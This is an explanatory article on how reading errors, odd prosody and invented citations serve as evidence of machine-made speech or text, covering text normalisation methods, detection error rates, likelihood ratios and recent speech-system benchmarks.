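# Reading errors, odd prosody and textual slips as evidence of machine-generated speech and writing

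## What is a tell, and when is it reliable?

Machine-generated speech and writing sometimes contain mistakes that a person would rarely make. A synthetic voice may read the year 1984 as a quantity, and a chatbot may cite a paper that nobody wrote. Many listeners and readers treat such slips as evidence of a machine, and whether they are right matters when fraud or authorship is in question. *A survey of AI-generated voices and their detection* (Sun, Yang and Lyu, 2026) cites a 2019 case in which fraudsters used AI to imitate a chief executive's voice and a UK energy company lost $243,000. Someone who takes a call like that, or an editor with a doubtful manuscript, often has little evidence beyond the voice or text itself.

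For months, callers to Washington State's Department of Licensing who chose Spanish heard an AI voice speaking English with a strong Spanish accent. *Washington roasted for using AI feature with heavily accented English* (Attanasio, 2026) reports that an Associated Press journalist heard the voice say in February, "Your estimated wait time is less than 'tres' minutes." Only the numbers were in Spanish. The agency's journalists reproduced the voice in Amazon's speech service, Polly, by selecting "Lucia", which imitates Castilian Spanish. The department said that its own staff had caused the fault and that it had fixed the problem. Digits are written the same way in English and Spanish, so a voice set to Spanish would probably read them in Spanish even in an English sentence.

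*Testing Our Foundations* (2026), a study of citations in computing-education papers, includes a written example, a reference whose title and venue belong to a real publication. The listed authors are prominent people in the field, but none of them wrote that paper, and they published nothing together that year.

Both slips are *tells*, features that a person can notice and name, and that count as evidence that a machine made the speech or text. Both are also *context errors*, slips in which the output is well formed but wrong for its context. "Tres" is a correct reading of the digit 3 in a Spanish sentence, and each part of the false reference is real and in its proper place, but the parts don't belong together. Language Log's *What's (still) wrong with text-to-speech?*, a linguistics blog post of February 2026, describes another context error, from the AI narration of *The Economist*. The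 synthetic voice read "The Supreme Court tariffs ruling reins in Donald Trump" as though tariffs were ruling reins inside him. Some tells are not context errors. Older synthetic voices had a robotic timbre that showed they were synthetic on any sentence, even one they read correctly.

### Tells and signal traces

Sun and colleagues list features that listeners can learn to listen for: pitch, pauses, audible breath, the small bursts of air in consonants at the start and end of words, and overall sound quality. A listener can point to any of these and argue about it. Detection software also uses *signal traces*, which are patterns that a listener could not describe. *Do Layer Rankings Survive Silence Trimming?* (2026) is about one of them, a "silence shortcut", in which software separates real recordings from fake ones by their silences rather than their speech. In writing, the nearest equivalent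 is a statistical regularity in word choice that is too faint to show in any one sentence.

The distinction has practical consequences. A bank clerk can learn a tell in a minute and explain it to a colleague. A signal trace reaches the clerk only as a score, and the clerk has to trust whoever built and tested the software. (A watermark, which a developer adds on purpose so that software can recognise the output later, is neither a tell nor an accidental trace.)

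### The machines

*Text-to-speech* (TTS) software turns written text into spoken audio. It first decides which words to say, a step called *text normalisation*. *A Chat About Boring Problems* (2023) gives the example of "1/4", which may be a fraction or a date depending on the surrounding text. In the standard design that Sun and colleagues describe, the software then converts the words into speech sounds, a model predicts the acoustic features of those sounds, and a vocoder produces the waveform. If the software also uses a numerical summary of a particular person's voice, the result is a *voice clone*. Some systems can extract this summary from a few seconds of recording.

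*Voice conversion* software takes a person's speech, separates what they said from how their voice sounds, and rebuilds the utterance in someone else's voice. Because the software doesn't read text, it doesn't make a machine's reading errors, so listening for a misread date won't expose a fraudster who uses it.

A *language model* is software that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next from the text so far. Chatbots run on such models. *GhostCite* (2026), a study of invalid citations, traces invented references to this process. The model assembles a reference from likely pieces, so it may attribute an invented computing-education paper to a well-known researcher in that field. An automated phone agent may use a language model to compose sentences and text-to-speech (TTS) software to speak them, so a single call can contain errors from both.

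### Measuring a judgement

Two numbers describe how well a person or program tells machine output from human output. The *hit rate* is the share of machine-made items correctly identified, and the *false alarm rate* is the share of human-made items wrongly called machine-made. A small experiment shows that a single accuracy figure is a poor substitute for the pair. In *Same Speaker, Not Human* (Malinka, Firc and colleagues, 2026), two practising forensic voice examiners listened to Czech sentences, some genuine and some cloned with ElevenLabs, a commercial voice service.

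| | Genuine sentences called synthetic | Cloned sentences called synthetic | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examiner A | 0 of 16 | 4 of 16 | 20 of 32 |
| Examiner B | 11 of 16 | 16 of 16 | 21 of 32 |

The two examiners are almost equally accurate but make opposite kinds of error. Examiner A has a hit rate of 25% and no false alarms. Examiner B has a hit rate of 100% and a false alarm rate of 69%, so B's verdict of "synthetic" is very weak evidence. Sixteen sentences of each kind are far too few to generalize about examiners, but they show why both rates are needed.

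Most detection software gives each item a score, and its user picks a threshold. Moving the threshold trades misses against false alarms. Researchers usually report the *equal error rate*, the error rate at the threshold where misses and false alarms are equally common. *Bona fide Cross Testing Reveals Weak Spot in Audio Deepfake Detection Systems* (2025) sets it out formally. Suppose a low score means "fake". At a threshold τ, the false alarm rate FA(τ) is the share of genuine recordings that score below τ, and the miss rate M(τ) is the share of fakes that score τ or higher. With a finite test set the two may never be exactly equal, so one takes the threshold τ* at which they are closest and averages them:

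EER = ½ [FA(τ*) + M(τ*)]

Papers label errors differently. In *Do Layer Rankings Survive Silence Trimming?*, a "miss" is a genuine recording that the software rejects, the reverse of the usage here. The equal error rate is the same under either definition.

Finding τ* requires a test set in which the fake items are already labelled, and a bank has no such labels for its incoming calls. It must set a threshold beforehand and hope that it works on those calls. Zhou and Wang (2026), in *When EER Hides Deployment Failure*, tested a detector that had an equal error rate of 0.21% on recordings like those in its training data. When they applied the same threshold to recordings from outside the laboratory, the detector rejected 78.7% of the genuine speech, even though its equal error rate on that collection was only 11.2%. A low equal error rate means that a good threshold exists, but the user may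 have no way of finding it.

### What one slip is worth

Hit rates and false alarm rates describe a judge's accuracy. The *likelihood ratio* measures the strength of a single piece of evidence, such as one misread date. It is how many times more probable the evidence is if a machine made the item than if a person did.

LR = P(evidence | machine) ÷ P(evidence | person)

A likelihood ratio above 1 favours the machine, a ratio below 1 favours the person, and a ratio of 1 favours neither. Forensic scientists use the same measure for many other questions, which can cause confusion. When a voice examiner reports a likelihood ratio, it normally compares "the same speaker" with "a different speaker", not a human with a machine. Malinka and colleagues found one entirely synthetic recording with a ratio of 32.7 in favour of the same speaker, well inside the range for genuine recordings, as you would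 expect from a good clone.

Here is an example with invented numbers. Suppose that a machine makes a noticeable slip in 4% of one-minute calls and a person does so in 1%. A slip then has a likelihood ratio of 4 ÷ 1 = 4. A clean call has a ratio of 96 ÷ 99, or about 0.97. Suppose also that, before anyone speaks, there is a 10% chance that the caller is a machine. In a thousand such calls one would expect:

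| | Machine | Person | Share made by machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calls with a slip | 4 | 9 | about 31% |
| Clean calls | 96 | 891 | about 9.7% |
| All calls | 100 | 900 | 10% |

Bayes' rule, which multiplies the prior odds by the likelihood ratio, gives the same answers. If the prior odds are 1 to 9 and the likelihood ratio is 4, the odds after a slip are 4 to 9, a probability of 4 in 13.

The slip has tripled the probability that a machine made the call, but the caller is still more likely to be a person. It is easy to mistake "four times more probable if a machine made the call" for "four to one that a machine made the call". The Forensic Science Regulator's *Forensic science activities* (2026), official guidance for expert witnesses in England and Wales, warns against this error, known as the transposed conditional or the prosecutor's fallacy. The second statement also depends on the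 prior probability that a call comes from a machine. If half of all calls came from machines, the same slip would raise the probability to 80%. The University of Dundee's *Quantifying probative value* includes a table for describing the strength of evidence taken alone, in which a ratio of 4 is "weak support" and moderate support starts at 10.

A clean call lowers the probability only from 10% to 9.7%, and making the slip rarer among people does not help. If people slipped in only one call in ten thousand, a slip would be 400 times as likely from a machine as from a person and would raise the probability to about 98%. A clean call would still leave it at about 9.6%, because machines that slip in 4% of calls produce no slip in the other 96%. A rare slip can therefore be good evidence when it occurs, but its absence shows almost nothing. A clean call is reassuring only if machines slip often.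 If they slipped in 90% of calls and people in 1%, a clean call would cut the probability to about 1%. Listening for longer helps a little. Ten clean minutes lower the invented 10% to about 7.6%, on the generous assumption that slips in different minutes are independent.

All of this assumes that either a machine or a person produced the speech or text, but not both. That is often true of a phone call, although voice conversion involves both. The assumption is less safe for text. In *On the Detectability of LLM-Generated Text*, Geng and Poibeau (2025) point out that researchers have no consistent definition of machine-generated text, since people edit model output and use models to polish their own writing. A false reference in a paper may be good evidence that a language model helped with the bibliography, but much weaker evidence about who wrote the argument.

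### Three conditions

A reliable tell must be common in machine output, rare in human output, and stable across systems and over time. Its frequencies in machine and human output determine its likelihood ratios, which measure how much its presence or absence should change the odds that a machine produced the sample. Its stability determines whether ratios measured on one system last year apply to the call or manuscript being examined.

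False references do badly on the first condition. *Testing Our Foundations* reports 30 fabricated references in 14 papers after a manual check of 464 candidates, and describes them as still relatively rare. The true number may be higher, because the check counted only references with verifiably false details. Even so, a clean bibliography is poor evidence that no language model helped with the paper. An author can remove this tell by looking up each reference before submission, without changing the rest of the machine's text.

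People tend to assume the second condition without checking it. *GhostCite* notes that early studies of citations, well before generative AI, found wrong authors, wrong years, wrong page numbers and even sources that did not exist. A commenter on Language Log describes an audiobook whose apparently human narrator rhymes the last syllable of "Nassau" with "cow" for more than half the book, then switches to the correct pronunciation. Such repeats should not count as separate evidence, since they all come from the same mistaken belief. The human rate also depends on who is speaking. Language Log's *Remaining problems with TTS* reports that the synthetic voice of *The New York Times* read the name of a pet squirrel, P'Nut, as "puh-NUT". The squirrel's owner would never say that, but a hurried newsreader with an unfamiliar script might. Defining the slip more narrowly lowers the human rate. Carelessness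 can easily produce a wrong page number, but it is much less likely to produce a real title with a full set of wrong but eminent authors. However, the narrower slip is also rarer in machine output, so its absence means even less.

Some tells are not stable across systems. Cabanac, Labbé and Magazinov (2021), in *Tortured phrases*, first described the "tortured phrases" found in scientific papers, of which the best known is "counterfeit consciousness" for "artificial intelligence". Hardly anyone would write that unaided, but it points to one kind of tool. When a publisher's retraction notice linked such phrases to large language models, Cabanac objected that they come from "text spinners", simple websites that replace words with synonyms from a thesaurus, as Retraction Watch reports in *Correction to a retraction highlights tortured phrases have been around longer*. An editor who finds one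 therefore has good reason to suspect a machine but little reason to suspect a chatbot, and a chatbot may have written all of a paper that contains none. Detection of synthetic voices also varies by system. The examiners whom Malinka and colleagues tested caught 84% of the fully synthetic Czech sentences from YourTTS, an open-source system of 2022, and 63% of those from ElevenLabs.

A tell can quickly become unreliable. Li and Sproat (2026), in *Last Words*, gave two of Anthropic's language models a few dozen examples of number names in each of six invented languages, then asked them to write out 500 new numbers. Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025, did poorly. Claude Opus 4.8, released eight months later, made almost no mistakes, and the few apparent ones came from faults in the researchers' set-up. The test used written number names, so it does not measure how often a commercial voice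 misreads a price or a date. But an error rate for number names measured on the first model would be badly wrong for the second.

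## Why do speech systems misread numbers, abbreviations and words spelled alike?

Written text leaves out much of what a reader says aloud. *Neural Models of Text Normalization for Speech Applications* (Zhang, Sproat and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of 123, which is read as "one hundred twenty three" in "123 pages" but "one twenty three" in "123 King Ave". An English speaker chooses the right reading without noticing. Text-to-speech software needs a procedure for choosing, and it makes reading errors when that procedure gives the wrong answer.

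### One sentence, step by step

Consider an invented sentence: "In 1984 Dr. Shaw paid £2.5 million for the lead mine at 120 Quarry Dr."

A classical system begins by splitting the text into items. Spaces are a poor guide, since "£2.5 million" contains one and yet has to stay whole, because the word "pounds" comes after "million". Full stops are no better. The one after the first "Dr." only marks an abbreviation, while the last one also ends the sentence. Next the system assigns each item to a class, such as date, money, measure or ordinary word, and expands it into words accordingly. It then chooses a pronunciation for each word, which matters most for a *homograph*, a word spelled like another but pronounced differently. Here are some of the ways in which these steps can go wrong:

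| Step | Right choice | Wrong choice | What the listener hears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Splitting | "£2.5 million" is one item | "£2.5" and "million" are separate | "two point five pounds million" |
| Classifying | 1984 is a year | 1984 is a quantity | "one thousand nine hundred eighty-four" |
| Expanding | The last "Dr." is "Drive" | It is "Doctor" | "one twenty Quarry Doctor" |
| Pronouncing | "lead" rhymes with "bed" | It rhymes with "need" | "the leed mine" |

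Finally, the system produces the sound. It can still misplace stress or pauses, but it has already chosen the words.

Each step in a speech system takes the previous step's result as given. If the system classes the year 1984 as a quantity, the later steps can all work correctly and still produce a fluent, well-pronounced misreading. A person who started to read the year as "one thousand nine hundred" would probably stumble and go back.

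### Hand-written grammars

Ebden and Sproat (2015) describe a mature set of hand-written rules in *The Kestrel TTS text normalization system*. Kestrel is the part of Google's speech software that splits, classifies and expands the text. Its rules are *weighted finite-state transducers*. A finite-state transducer is a set of states joined by arrows. Each arrow matches a piece of input and produces a piece of output, so a path from start to finish turns one string into another. Where several paths fit the same text, the system takes the one with the lowest total weight.

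Kestrel classifies text and expands it into words in separate steps. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, one set of rules recognises "Jan. 1, 2012" as a date and stores the month, day and year in a record. Another set turns the record into "January the first twenty twelve". For "$30", the record holds a currency and an amount, and the system swaps their order so that "dollars" comes last.

Rules of this kind can be very accurate, but even Kestrel, a heavily engineered commercial system, makes errors. In *RNN Approaches to Text Normalization* (Sproat and Jaitly, 2016), a manual check of about 1,000 examples of its output suggested an error rate of roughly 0.1% for English and 2.1% for Russian. The largest group of Russian errors were years read as plain numbers ("twelve") where Russian requires the ordinal form ("twelfth").

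A grammar covers only the formats its writers thought of. Zhang and colleagues list some that earlier classifications had missed, including "S01/E02" for a television episode, "4.5/5" for a rating, "20/20" for eyesight and "Nc6" for a chess move. Each is read differently, so each needs its own rule. Engineers are still adding such rules. *THA* (2026), a grammar for Khmer, the language of Cambodia, covers 17 classes, including local licence plates, French-style times such as "8h30" and football formations such as "4-4-2". NVIDIA's *Text Normalization*, the documentation for a similar set of English rules, refers to "a long tail of special cases".

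Abbreviations whose reading depends on context are hard to handle with rules. A rule might read "Dr." as "Doctor" before a capitalised name and as "Drive" after one. This works when there is a name on only one side, but it doesn't settle how to read "They moved to Quarry Dr. Shaw stayed behind", where there is a name on both.

When no rule fits, the result is often clumsy but harmless. Kestrel left "ed" unexpanded in "3rd ed" and read the "id" in "id: G000404" as a word instead of two letters, but a listener could probably still work out what the text said. These errors are also repeatable, so an engineer who hears one can add a rule. But a rule can also produce errors that are harder to notice. The Khmer grammar reads numeric dates with the day first unless only the other order is possible. If an American writes 04/07/2026 for 7 April, the system would read it as 4 July, and the audio would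 give no sign of the mistake.

### Learning from examples

Writing grammars takes expertise and has to be redone for each language, so Sproat and Jaitly tried to replace the rules with a recurrent neural network, which processes a sequence one element at a time. To train it, they needed pairs of written and spoken forms, which hardly exist because English speakers don't need to be told that "6ft" is "six feet". Sproat and Jaitly therefore ran 1.1 billion words of English Wikipedia and 290 million words of Russian through Kestrel and trained networks to reproduce its output.

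Their better design took in the characters of each item, with three words of context on either side, and wrote out the spoken form. It agreed with Kestrel on 99.7% of some 92,000 items of English text held back from training. But it read "2 mA" (two milliamperes) as "two million liters" and "18:00:00Z" as "eighteen hundred cubic minutes". An earlier design, with 99.3% agreement, read "£900 million" as "nine hundred million euros" and "60" as "six".

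The average is high mainly because most of the test was easy. Of the 92,416 test items, 85,755 were ordinary words or punctuation marks. A program that left every word alone and treated every punctuation mark as silence would have scored about 93%. Only 36 items were sums of money. The network got 35 of them right, but misreading all 36 would have lowered its overall accuracy by only 0.04 percentage points. Only eight items were times of day, and the network misread two. It also helped that 99.5% of the individual test items had appeared in the training text. On the English items that had not, accuracy was 90.6%.

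The network can read "pounds" as "euros" because networks of this type learn to group words that occur in similar contexts, and both words follow "million". Sproat and Jaitly note that the same property is useful in many other tasks. When a system reads a price aloud, however, substituting a similar word makes the price wrong. In the earlier design, one network proposed readings and a separate language model chose among them. In about 71% of the errors, the right reading was among the proposals but the language model did not choose it. "Twenty seconds" and "twenty kilograms" are both good English, so a model of what is good English has little basis for choosing between them.

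Zhang and colleagues call the worst of these *unrecoverable errors*. If a system reads "the road is 45 km long" as "thirty five kilometers long", the listener hears a false distance and has no way to recover the true one. Reading it as "forty five kilometer long" is ungrammatical, but the listener still learns the correct distance.

The harm a reading error does is generally a poor guide to how easily it reveals a machine. A listener who can't see the text has no reason to question "nine hundred million euros", because it is a normal phrase. Only someone who already knows the figure, such as a customer hearing their own balance, would notice the error. "Forty five kilometer long" and "Quarry Doctor" do much less harm and are far easier to notice. There are exceptions, such as "eighteen hundred cubic minutes", which is both misleading and absurd.

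Sproat and Jaitly ended with a challenge to build a purely neural system that would never read £ as dollars or euros. In *Text Normalization using Memory Augmented Neural Networks*, Pramanik and Hussain (2018) gave their network a separate memory that it could write to and read from. They reported fewer "silly" errors, though some remained. Sproat issued a further challenge in 2022.

### Filtering with a covering grammar

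The remedy that worked was to bring back some of the rules in a *covering grammar*, which lists the readings a written form could have without deciding which is right in context. For "3mA" it allows "three milliampere" and "three milliamperes" but excludes "three million liters". Such a grammar is much easier to write than a full one. Sproat and Jaitly's version for money and measures had about 150 lines and a list of some 450 expressions. Zhang and colleagues learned most of theirs from data, using about 300 examples for the number names.

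As the network generates each word, it scores every word in its vocabulary, and the filter removes those the grammar doesn't allow. Suppose the input is "123" and the grammar allows "one two three" and "one twenty three". After "one", the filter leaves only "two" and "twenty", even if "ten" has the highest score, and the network continues with whichever of the two scores higher.

Zhang and colleagues tested the filter on about a million items of newer Wikipedia text, where measures were divided into items somewhat differently than in the training data. Accuracy on English measures rose from 73.3% to 88.5%. Among the measures whose readings the filter changed, errors fell from 453 to 75. Most of those 75 were slips such as "forty five minute", and only one was unrecoverable, a "4 kg" read as "four grams" because of a fault in the learned grammar. On a smaller, hand-corrected collection, the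 filter changed 80 readings, and every change removed an unrecoverable error.

However, a covering grammar can't determine which of two permitted readings is correct. For "10000" the grammar allowed both "ten thousand" and "one o o o o", and the network produced the second. Without the filter it had produced "one thousand", which is worse for the listener but sounds natural, so the filter replaced a hidden error with a noticeable one. A grammar that permits 1984 both as a year and as a quantity will also let the misread year through. Covering grammars protect the content of a message but let through many of the slips that could be evidence of machine-generated speech.

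With the filter, the neural system got 0.28% of items wrong on the hand-corrected text, compared with an estimated 0.67% for Kestrel. Some of its remaining errors were bizarre, of a kind Kestrel did not make. It read the Roman numeral "II" as "the third" and, in rare cases, replaced an ordinary word with an unrelated one, such as "but" with "Sunday".

### Speech models that take raw text

A covering grammar can only check words. Zhang and colleagues warned in 2019 that it would therefore have nothing to check in a system that turned raw text directly into sound. They wrote that the only remedy for errors would be adding training examples "and hoping for the best", and they doubted that such systems would replace industrial ones in the near term.

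Developers have since built them. Du, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *CosyVoice 3*, describe a speech model from Alibaba that can take text with its digits and symbols intact. They wanted to escape hand-written rules, which kept running into symbols that no rule covered. To teach the model to read raw text, they made extra training pairs, each consisting of raw text and matching audio, in three ways:

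- A rule-based module wrote the raw text out in words, and the previous model, CosyVoice 2, spoke the result.
- A language model, Qwen-Max, did the writing out, and CosyVoice 2 again supplied the speech.
- Qwen-Max worked backwards from existing recordings, turning the words of each transcript into digits and symbols.

The model learns from raw text paired with audio, without a version that spells out numbers and abbreviations as words. Du and colleagues report that the new system reads raw text directly and handles special symbols better.

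With this approach, a speech system can learn errors introduced when the training pairs are made. In the first two methods, the audio contains whatever reading the rules or the language model chose, so the system learns their mistakes too. Sproat and Jaitly had seen this happen with Kestrel, which silently corrected faulty Russian grammar in sums of money, and their network learned to do the same. The third method avoids this problem in the audio because the recording already exists, but Qwen-Max may write the digits in a way that no author would. Reading raw text also remains difficult. In *Qwen-Audio-3.0-TTS*, Xiang, Wen and colleagues (2026) found that the larger CosyVoice 3 model correctly read 54.2% of the English items in a test of numbers, codes, formulas and similar expressions.

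Apple researchers kept normalisation as a separate step but gave the job to a language model. *PolyNorm* (Wong, Alshehri and colleagues, 2025) uses a prompt containing a list of categories, a few general rules and worked examples in the language concerned. The model then rewrites each new sentence in words. The method is meant to prevent mistakes such as reading "Dr" as "Doctor" instead of "Drive" in an address. The paper also gives the example of the dash, which is read as "to" in a football score of 3-2 but is silent in a phone number. The language model can usually infer the reading from the rest of the sentence, so it doesn't need an explicit rule for each case, as a grammar does.

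One test compared PolyNorm, which uses a language model, with the rules used in Apple's Siri, on 540 items in each of eight languages. It measured the word error rate, here the share of words that differ from a reference version checked by experts. In English, PolyNorm's rate was 4.28% with OpenAI's GPT-4o, against 9.84% for Siri's rules. With the smaller GPT-4o-mini, PolyNorm still had a lower error rate than the rules in seven of the eight languages, but a slightly higher one in Lithuanian.

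The comparison probably overstates the language model's advantage, because Apple had not tuned Siri's rules to the test and the listed errors include the German "fünf und vierzig" for "fünfundvierzig" (forty-five), a difference in spacing that no one would hear. Still, the improvement is large. The design also has a practical advantage over CosyVoice 3's because it outputs text, which a person or a covering grammar can inspect before the system speaks.

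### Homographs, names and foreign words

A system that expands numbers correctly can still misread homographs, words such as "lead" that are spelled alike but pronounced differently. Grammar is enough to distinguish some of them, such as "read" in "I will read the book" and in "she read it last week". Others, such as "bass" the fish and "bass" the voice, are both nouns, so only the meaning of the sentence separates them.

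Gorman, Mazovetskiy and Nikolaev (2018), in *Improving homograph disambiguation with supervised machine learning*, compared Google's hand-written rules for English homographs with classifiers trained on a small set of labelled examples. As with numbers, the best approach was to combine the two, which was significantly more accurate than using either alone. They report that the two best systems handled all of Google's American English speech traffic.

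Homograph errors depend heavily on how much of the pronunciation the spelling shows. Everyday Tagalog, a language of the Philippines, usually omits the accents that tell certain words apart. *TDR* (2026) tested a recent speech model on Tagalog sentences containing such words, and human annotators judged which word they heard. From plain spelling, the model chose the wrong word in 35.66% of 129 clips. When a language model first restored the accent on that word, the error rate fell to 12.40%. Correct accents supplied by the researchers lowered the rate hardly any further, so most of the remaining errors came from the speech model misreading correctly accented words.

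Proper names cause a different problem, because they may not appear in the system's training data. Du and colleagues attribute many mispronunciations to words that are rare or missing in the training data, and to Chinese characters with more than one reading. Older systems let an operator type the exact sounds, but models that take ordinary text often don't. *SpeechSplice* (Kurihara, Ukita and colleagues, 2026) also describes this gap.

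Both groups offer ways to correct misreadings. Du and colleagues trained CosyVoice 3 on sentences in which phonetic spellings replaced some of the words, so users can spell a difficult name phonetically within ordinary text. They replaced only words and characters that have a single pronunciation, presumably to ensure that the phonetic spelling matched the recording. Kurihara and colleagues change the model's internal representation of the text, without retraining. Native listeners heard the intended reading in at least 98.6% of judgements. The method works better with some speech model designs than others.

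However, somebody has to notice the error before correcting it. A publisher can check an audiobook, and a fraudster with a thirty-second script can listen to the recording a few times before making the call. When an automated agent composes its replies during a conversation, nobody can check the audio before the listener hears it. Misread names are therefore more likely to go uncorrected in live, unscripted speech than in a prepared recording.

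Foreign words pose the problems of both names and context, because the system has to decide which language's rules apply. *VietNormalizer* (2026), a software library for Vietnamese, uses a dictionary to respell loanwords, so that "container" becomes "cong-te-no". This suits Vietnamese listeners but only works for words in the dictionary. The problem is worse when two languages share symbols, as English and Spanish share the digit that Washington State's phone line read as "tres". Japanese and Chinese share many characters. When CosyVoice 2 read Chinese in a Japanese speaker's voice, a speech recogniser's transcript had an error rate of 48.1%. Du and colleagues traced the errors to the shared characters and converted all Japanese text to kana, a phonetic script. The smaller CosyVoice 3 model had an error rate of 6.86% on the same task, although it also had far more training data.

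### Voice conversion and scripts in words

In voice conversion a person does the reading, so none of these errors can arise, and a mispronounced name is the speaker's own mistake.

Text-to-speech software can also avoid most of this work if a language model automatically spells out the script's numbers and abbreviations first. *Voice-Native LLMs Hear Frustration but Do Not Listen to It* (2026) includes a prompt instructing a model to write numbers, dates, abbreviations and symbols as words for a speech system, while leaving proper names unchanged. A phone agent that runs on a language model could have similar instructions for its own replies, so that the speech software would have no digits to misread.

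The risk of error moves to whoever or whatever writes the script. *CoSE-E* (2026), a test of speech that mixes languages in business settings, used a few fixed rules and then a language model to prepare its scripts. One rule spells out any free-standing number of four or more digits digit by digit, which is right for a customer number but would turn the year 1984 into "one nine eight four". Another puts every digit into English, whatever the language of the sentence, because multilingual speakers conventionally say technical identifiers that way. So a number in a different language from the rest of the sentence, which was a fault on the Washington phone line, can also be what a person would say.

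Writing out numbers and abbreviations as words doesn't settle how to pronounce words that are spelled alike. The invented sentence becomes "In nineteen eighty-four Doctor Shaw paid two point five million pounds for the lead mine at one twenty Quarry Drive", and a system could still read "lead" as "leed". Anyone who hears this mistake in a trial run can type "led" instead.

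## How often do current speech systems still misread text?

Current speech systems seldom misread ordinary sentences. When researchers fill the sentences with prices, codes and abbreviations, the systems fail on between about 4% and more than half of the items, depending on the system and how the researchers judge it. The best language models can now write out number names almost perfectly, a task neural systems long struggled with, but that result comes from text, not speech.

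### Writing numbers as words

In *Boring Problems Are Sometimes the Most Interesting*, Sproat (2022) challenged researchers to build a purely neural system that normalised text without making unrecoverable errors. Neural systems of the time sometimes misread a number by a power of ten, such as 100,000 as "ten thousand", and adding thousands of training examples did not eliminate these errors. Sproat argued that their rarity made the problem worse, because a developer might never see one in testing and so could never be sure that the system would not completely misread a number.

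Researchers at NVIDIA and the City University of New York replied in *A Chat About Boring Problems*. They showed GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.0 a few dozen worked examples, collected 20 answers for each new sentence and kept the most common one. On 7,551 sentences, GPT-4.0 made 108 errors and Google's rule-based Kestrel made 174. The researchers examined only the 540 cases where the two systems differed, so they would have missed any error both made.

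GPT-4.0 made nine errors from which a listener could not recover the text, the kind Sproat cared about, while Kestrel made one. GPT-4.0 read "cd 004913" as "c d four zero four nine one three", which sounds like a plausible catalogue number, and in one sentence it replaced "mooted" with "suggested". A listener without the text could not notice such errors. Kestrel read "student stories of 9/11" as "nine elevenths", which any listener would notice. Most of Kestrel's errors (143 of 174) were awkward but recoverable readings, and GPT-4.0 made only 64 of those.

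By October 2026, Li and Sproat considered the number-name part of the problem practically solved. They invented six languages because any real language's number names may have been in a model's training data. The simplest language builds every number from words for 1 to 9, 10, 100 and 1,000. Others have irregular teens and tens, put units before tens as German does, or change sounds where two words meet. Two reverse the word order in large numbers, so that 1,000 is "one thousand" but 2,000 is "thousand two".

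The prompt for each language included the names of all the numbers from 1 to 30, and the 500 test numbers were all below a million. Li and Sproat told the two Claude models not to use the web. The models worked out the answers by reasoning in one version of the test and wrote a program to produce them in another. Claude Sonnet 4.5 got almost no numbers completely right with its programs, and it still did very badly in three of the six languages by reasoning alone.

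Claude Opus 4.8 made no errors in four languages. Its answers differed from the answer key only in the two languages with the reversed order, where the key was wrong. Li and Sproat had meant to make an exception for the multiplier "one", but their program applied it to every multiplier beginning with the digit 1. The key therefore gave 163,080 as the equivalent of "one hundred sixty-three thousand eighty", while Opus put "thousand" first, as the intended rule required. Li and Sproat had also left three useful examples, including 100,000 and 200,000, out of the prompts for these languages. They concluded that Opus had in effect performed the task perfectly.

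This doesn't fully rule out the rare errors that worry Sproat. By a common rule of thumb, a system that makes no errors in *n* independent trials could still have a true error rate of about 3 ÷ *n*. For 3,000 numbers that is 0.1%, close to GPT-4.0's rate of nine unrecoverable errors in 7,551 sentences. Li and Sproat say only that English number reading is "mostly" solved, because nobody can test every number and neural models make errors in unpredictable places.

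The experiment also involved no audio. It shows that a language model could prepare number names correctly for a speech system, but many speech systems take raw text instead.

### The same kinds of text, read aloud

Xiang and colleagues tested speech systems on raw text in July 2026, when they introduced Alibaba's Qwen-Audio-3.0-TTS. Their test has 1,375 Chinese and English cases, each containing an expression that a system has to put into words. Qwen-Audio-3.0-TTS had the best overall score of six systems in both languages, with 68.7% in Chinese and 65.7% in English. The English results by category were:

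| Category | Example | Qwen-Audio-3.0-TTS | Best of the other five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers, dates and times | 2023-12-01 | 78.2% | 78.7% |
| Money and finance | €99.99 | 82.8% | 77.0% |
| Abbreviations and acronyms | CRISPR | 59.4% | 63.3% |
| Codes and addresses | V3.2.1 | 61.5% | 47.1% |
| Formulas, units and symbols | ΔG = ΔH − TΔS | 45.1% | 44.1% |
| All | | 65.7% | 60.5% |

The failure on more than a fifth of numbers, dates and times is more surprising than the failure on formulas, because language models handle number names well in text. Xiang and colleagues left commercial services such as ElevenLabs out of this comparison, though they included them in other tests. Alibaba has also released a successor, Qwen-Audio-3.1-TTS-Plus, which now ranks first for listener preference in *Best Provider Voice Text to Speech (TTS) Models*, a ranking by the independent testing company Artificial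 Analysis.

The percentages are also less exact than they look, because they depend on automatic transcripts. A language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, compared a speech recogniser's transcript of each clip with a list of acceptable readings, without access to the audio. It was instructed to ignore the recogniser's mistakes, but it could not reliably distinguish them from the speech system's mistakes using the transcript alone.

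Errors can also disappear in transcription. As *The Hidden Cost of Digits* (2026) explains, modern recognisers have learned to produce text as people write it, with numerals and abbreviations. If a voice reads the year 1984 as a quantity, the recogniser may still write "1984", which hides the error from the judge. Transcripts can hide misread homographs too. Cartesia, which sells speech software, gives the example "I had to wind the old clock before the wind picked up outside." A voice could confuse the two pronunciations of "wind" and still get a perfect transcript.

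*CN-NewsTTS Bench* (2026), a test of seven commercial systems on Chinese news text, rejects plain transcript comparison because it doesn't establish which meaning of a symbol the voice conveyed. A hyphen between two numbers may mark a score or a range, and a hyphen before a number may mean "minus" or be part of the name of a military model.

### Judges that listen

*EmergentTTS-Eval* (Manku, Tang and colleagues, 2025) used Gemini 2.5 Pro to judge from recordings which of two systems read the same text better. The 1,645 texts cover emotion, questions, foreign words and several other difficulties. The "complex pronunciation" category contains email addresses, phone numbers, equations, abbreviations and tongue-twisters. All the open-source systems did badly in this category, misreading decimals and dropping digits. The commercial systems did better, though Gemini flagged occasional mispronounced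 words and omitted dates in the speech from OpenAI's models.

Manku and colleagues also tried rewriting the difficult texts before OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini-tts read them. They compared the results with a baseline from the same speech model, so a win rate of 50% would mean no improvement, with ties counted as half a win:

| Preparation of the text | Win rate |
|---|---|
| None | 51.7% |
| WeText, a conventional normaliser | 50.1% |
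| GPT-4.1-mini, a language model | 76.7% |

WeText made some readings worse. It turned "$1,890.125375" into "one thousand eight hundred and ninety point one dollars", followed by the remaining digits as a separate number, "twenty five thousand three hundred and seventy five". Even a voice that read this text perfectly would get the price wrong. WeText also expanded "SQL" into separate letters, which is correct, but the judge preferred the baseline's "sequel". GPT-4.1-mini avoided many of these problems, but not all.

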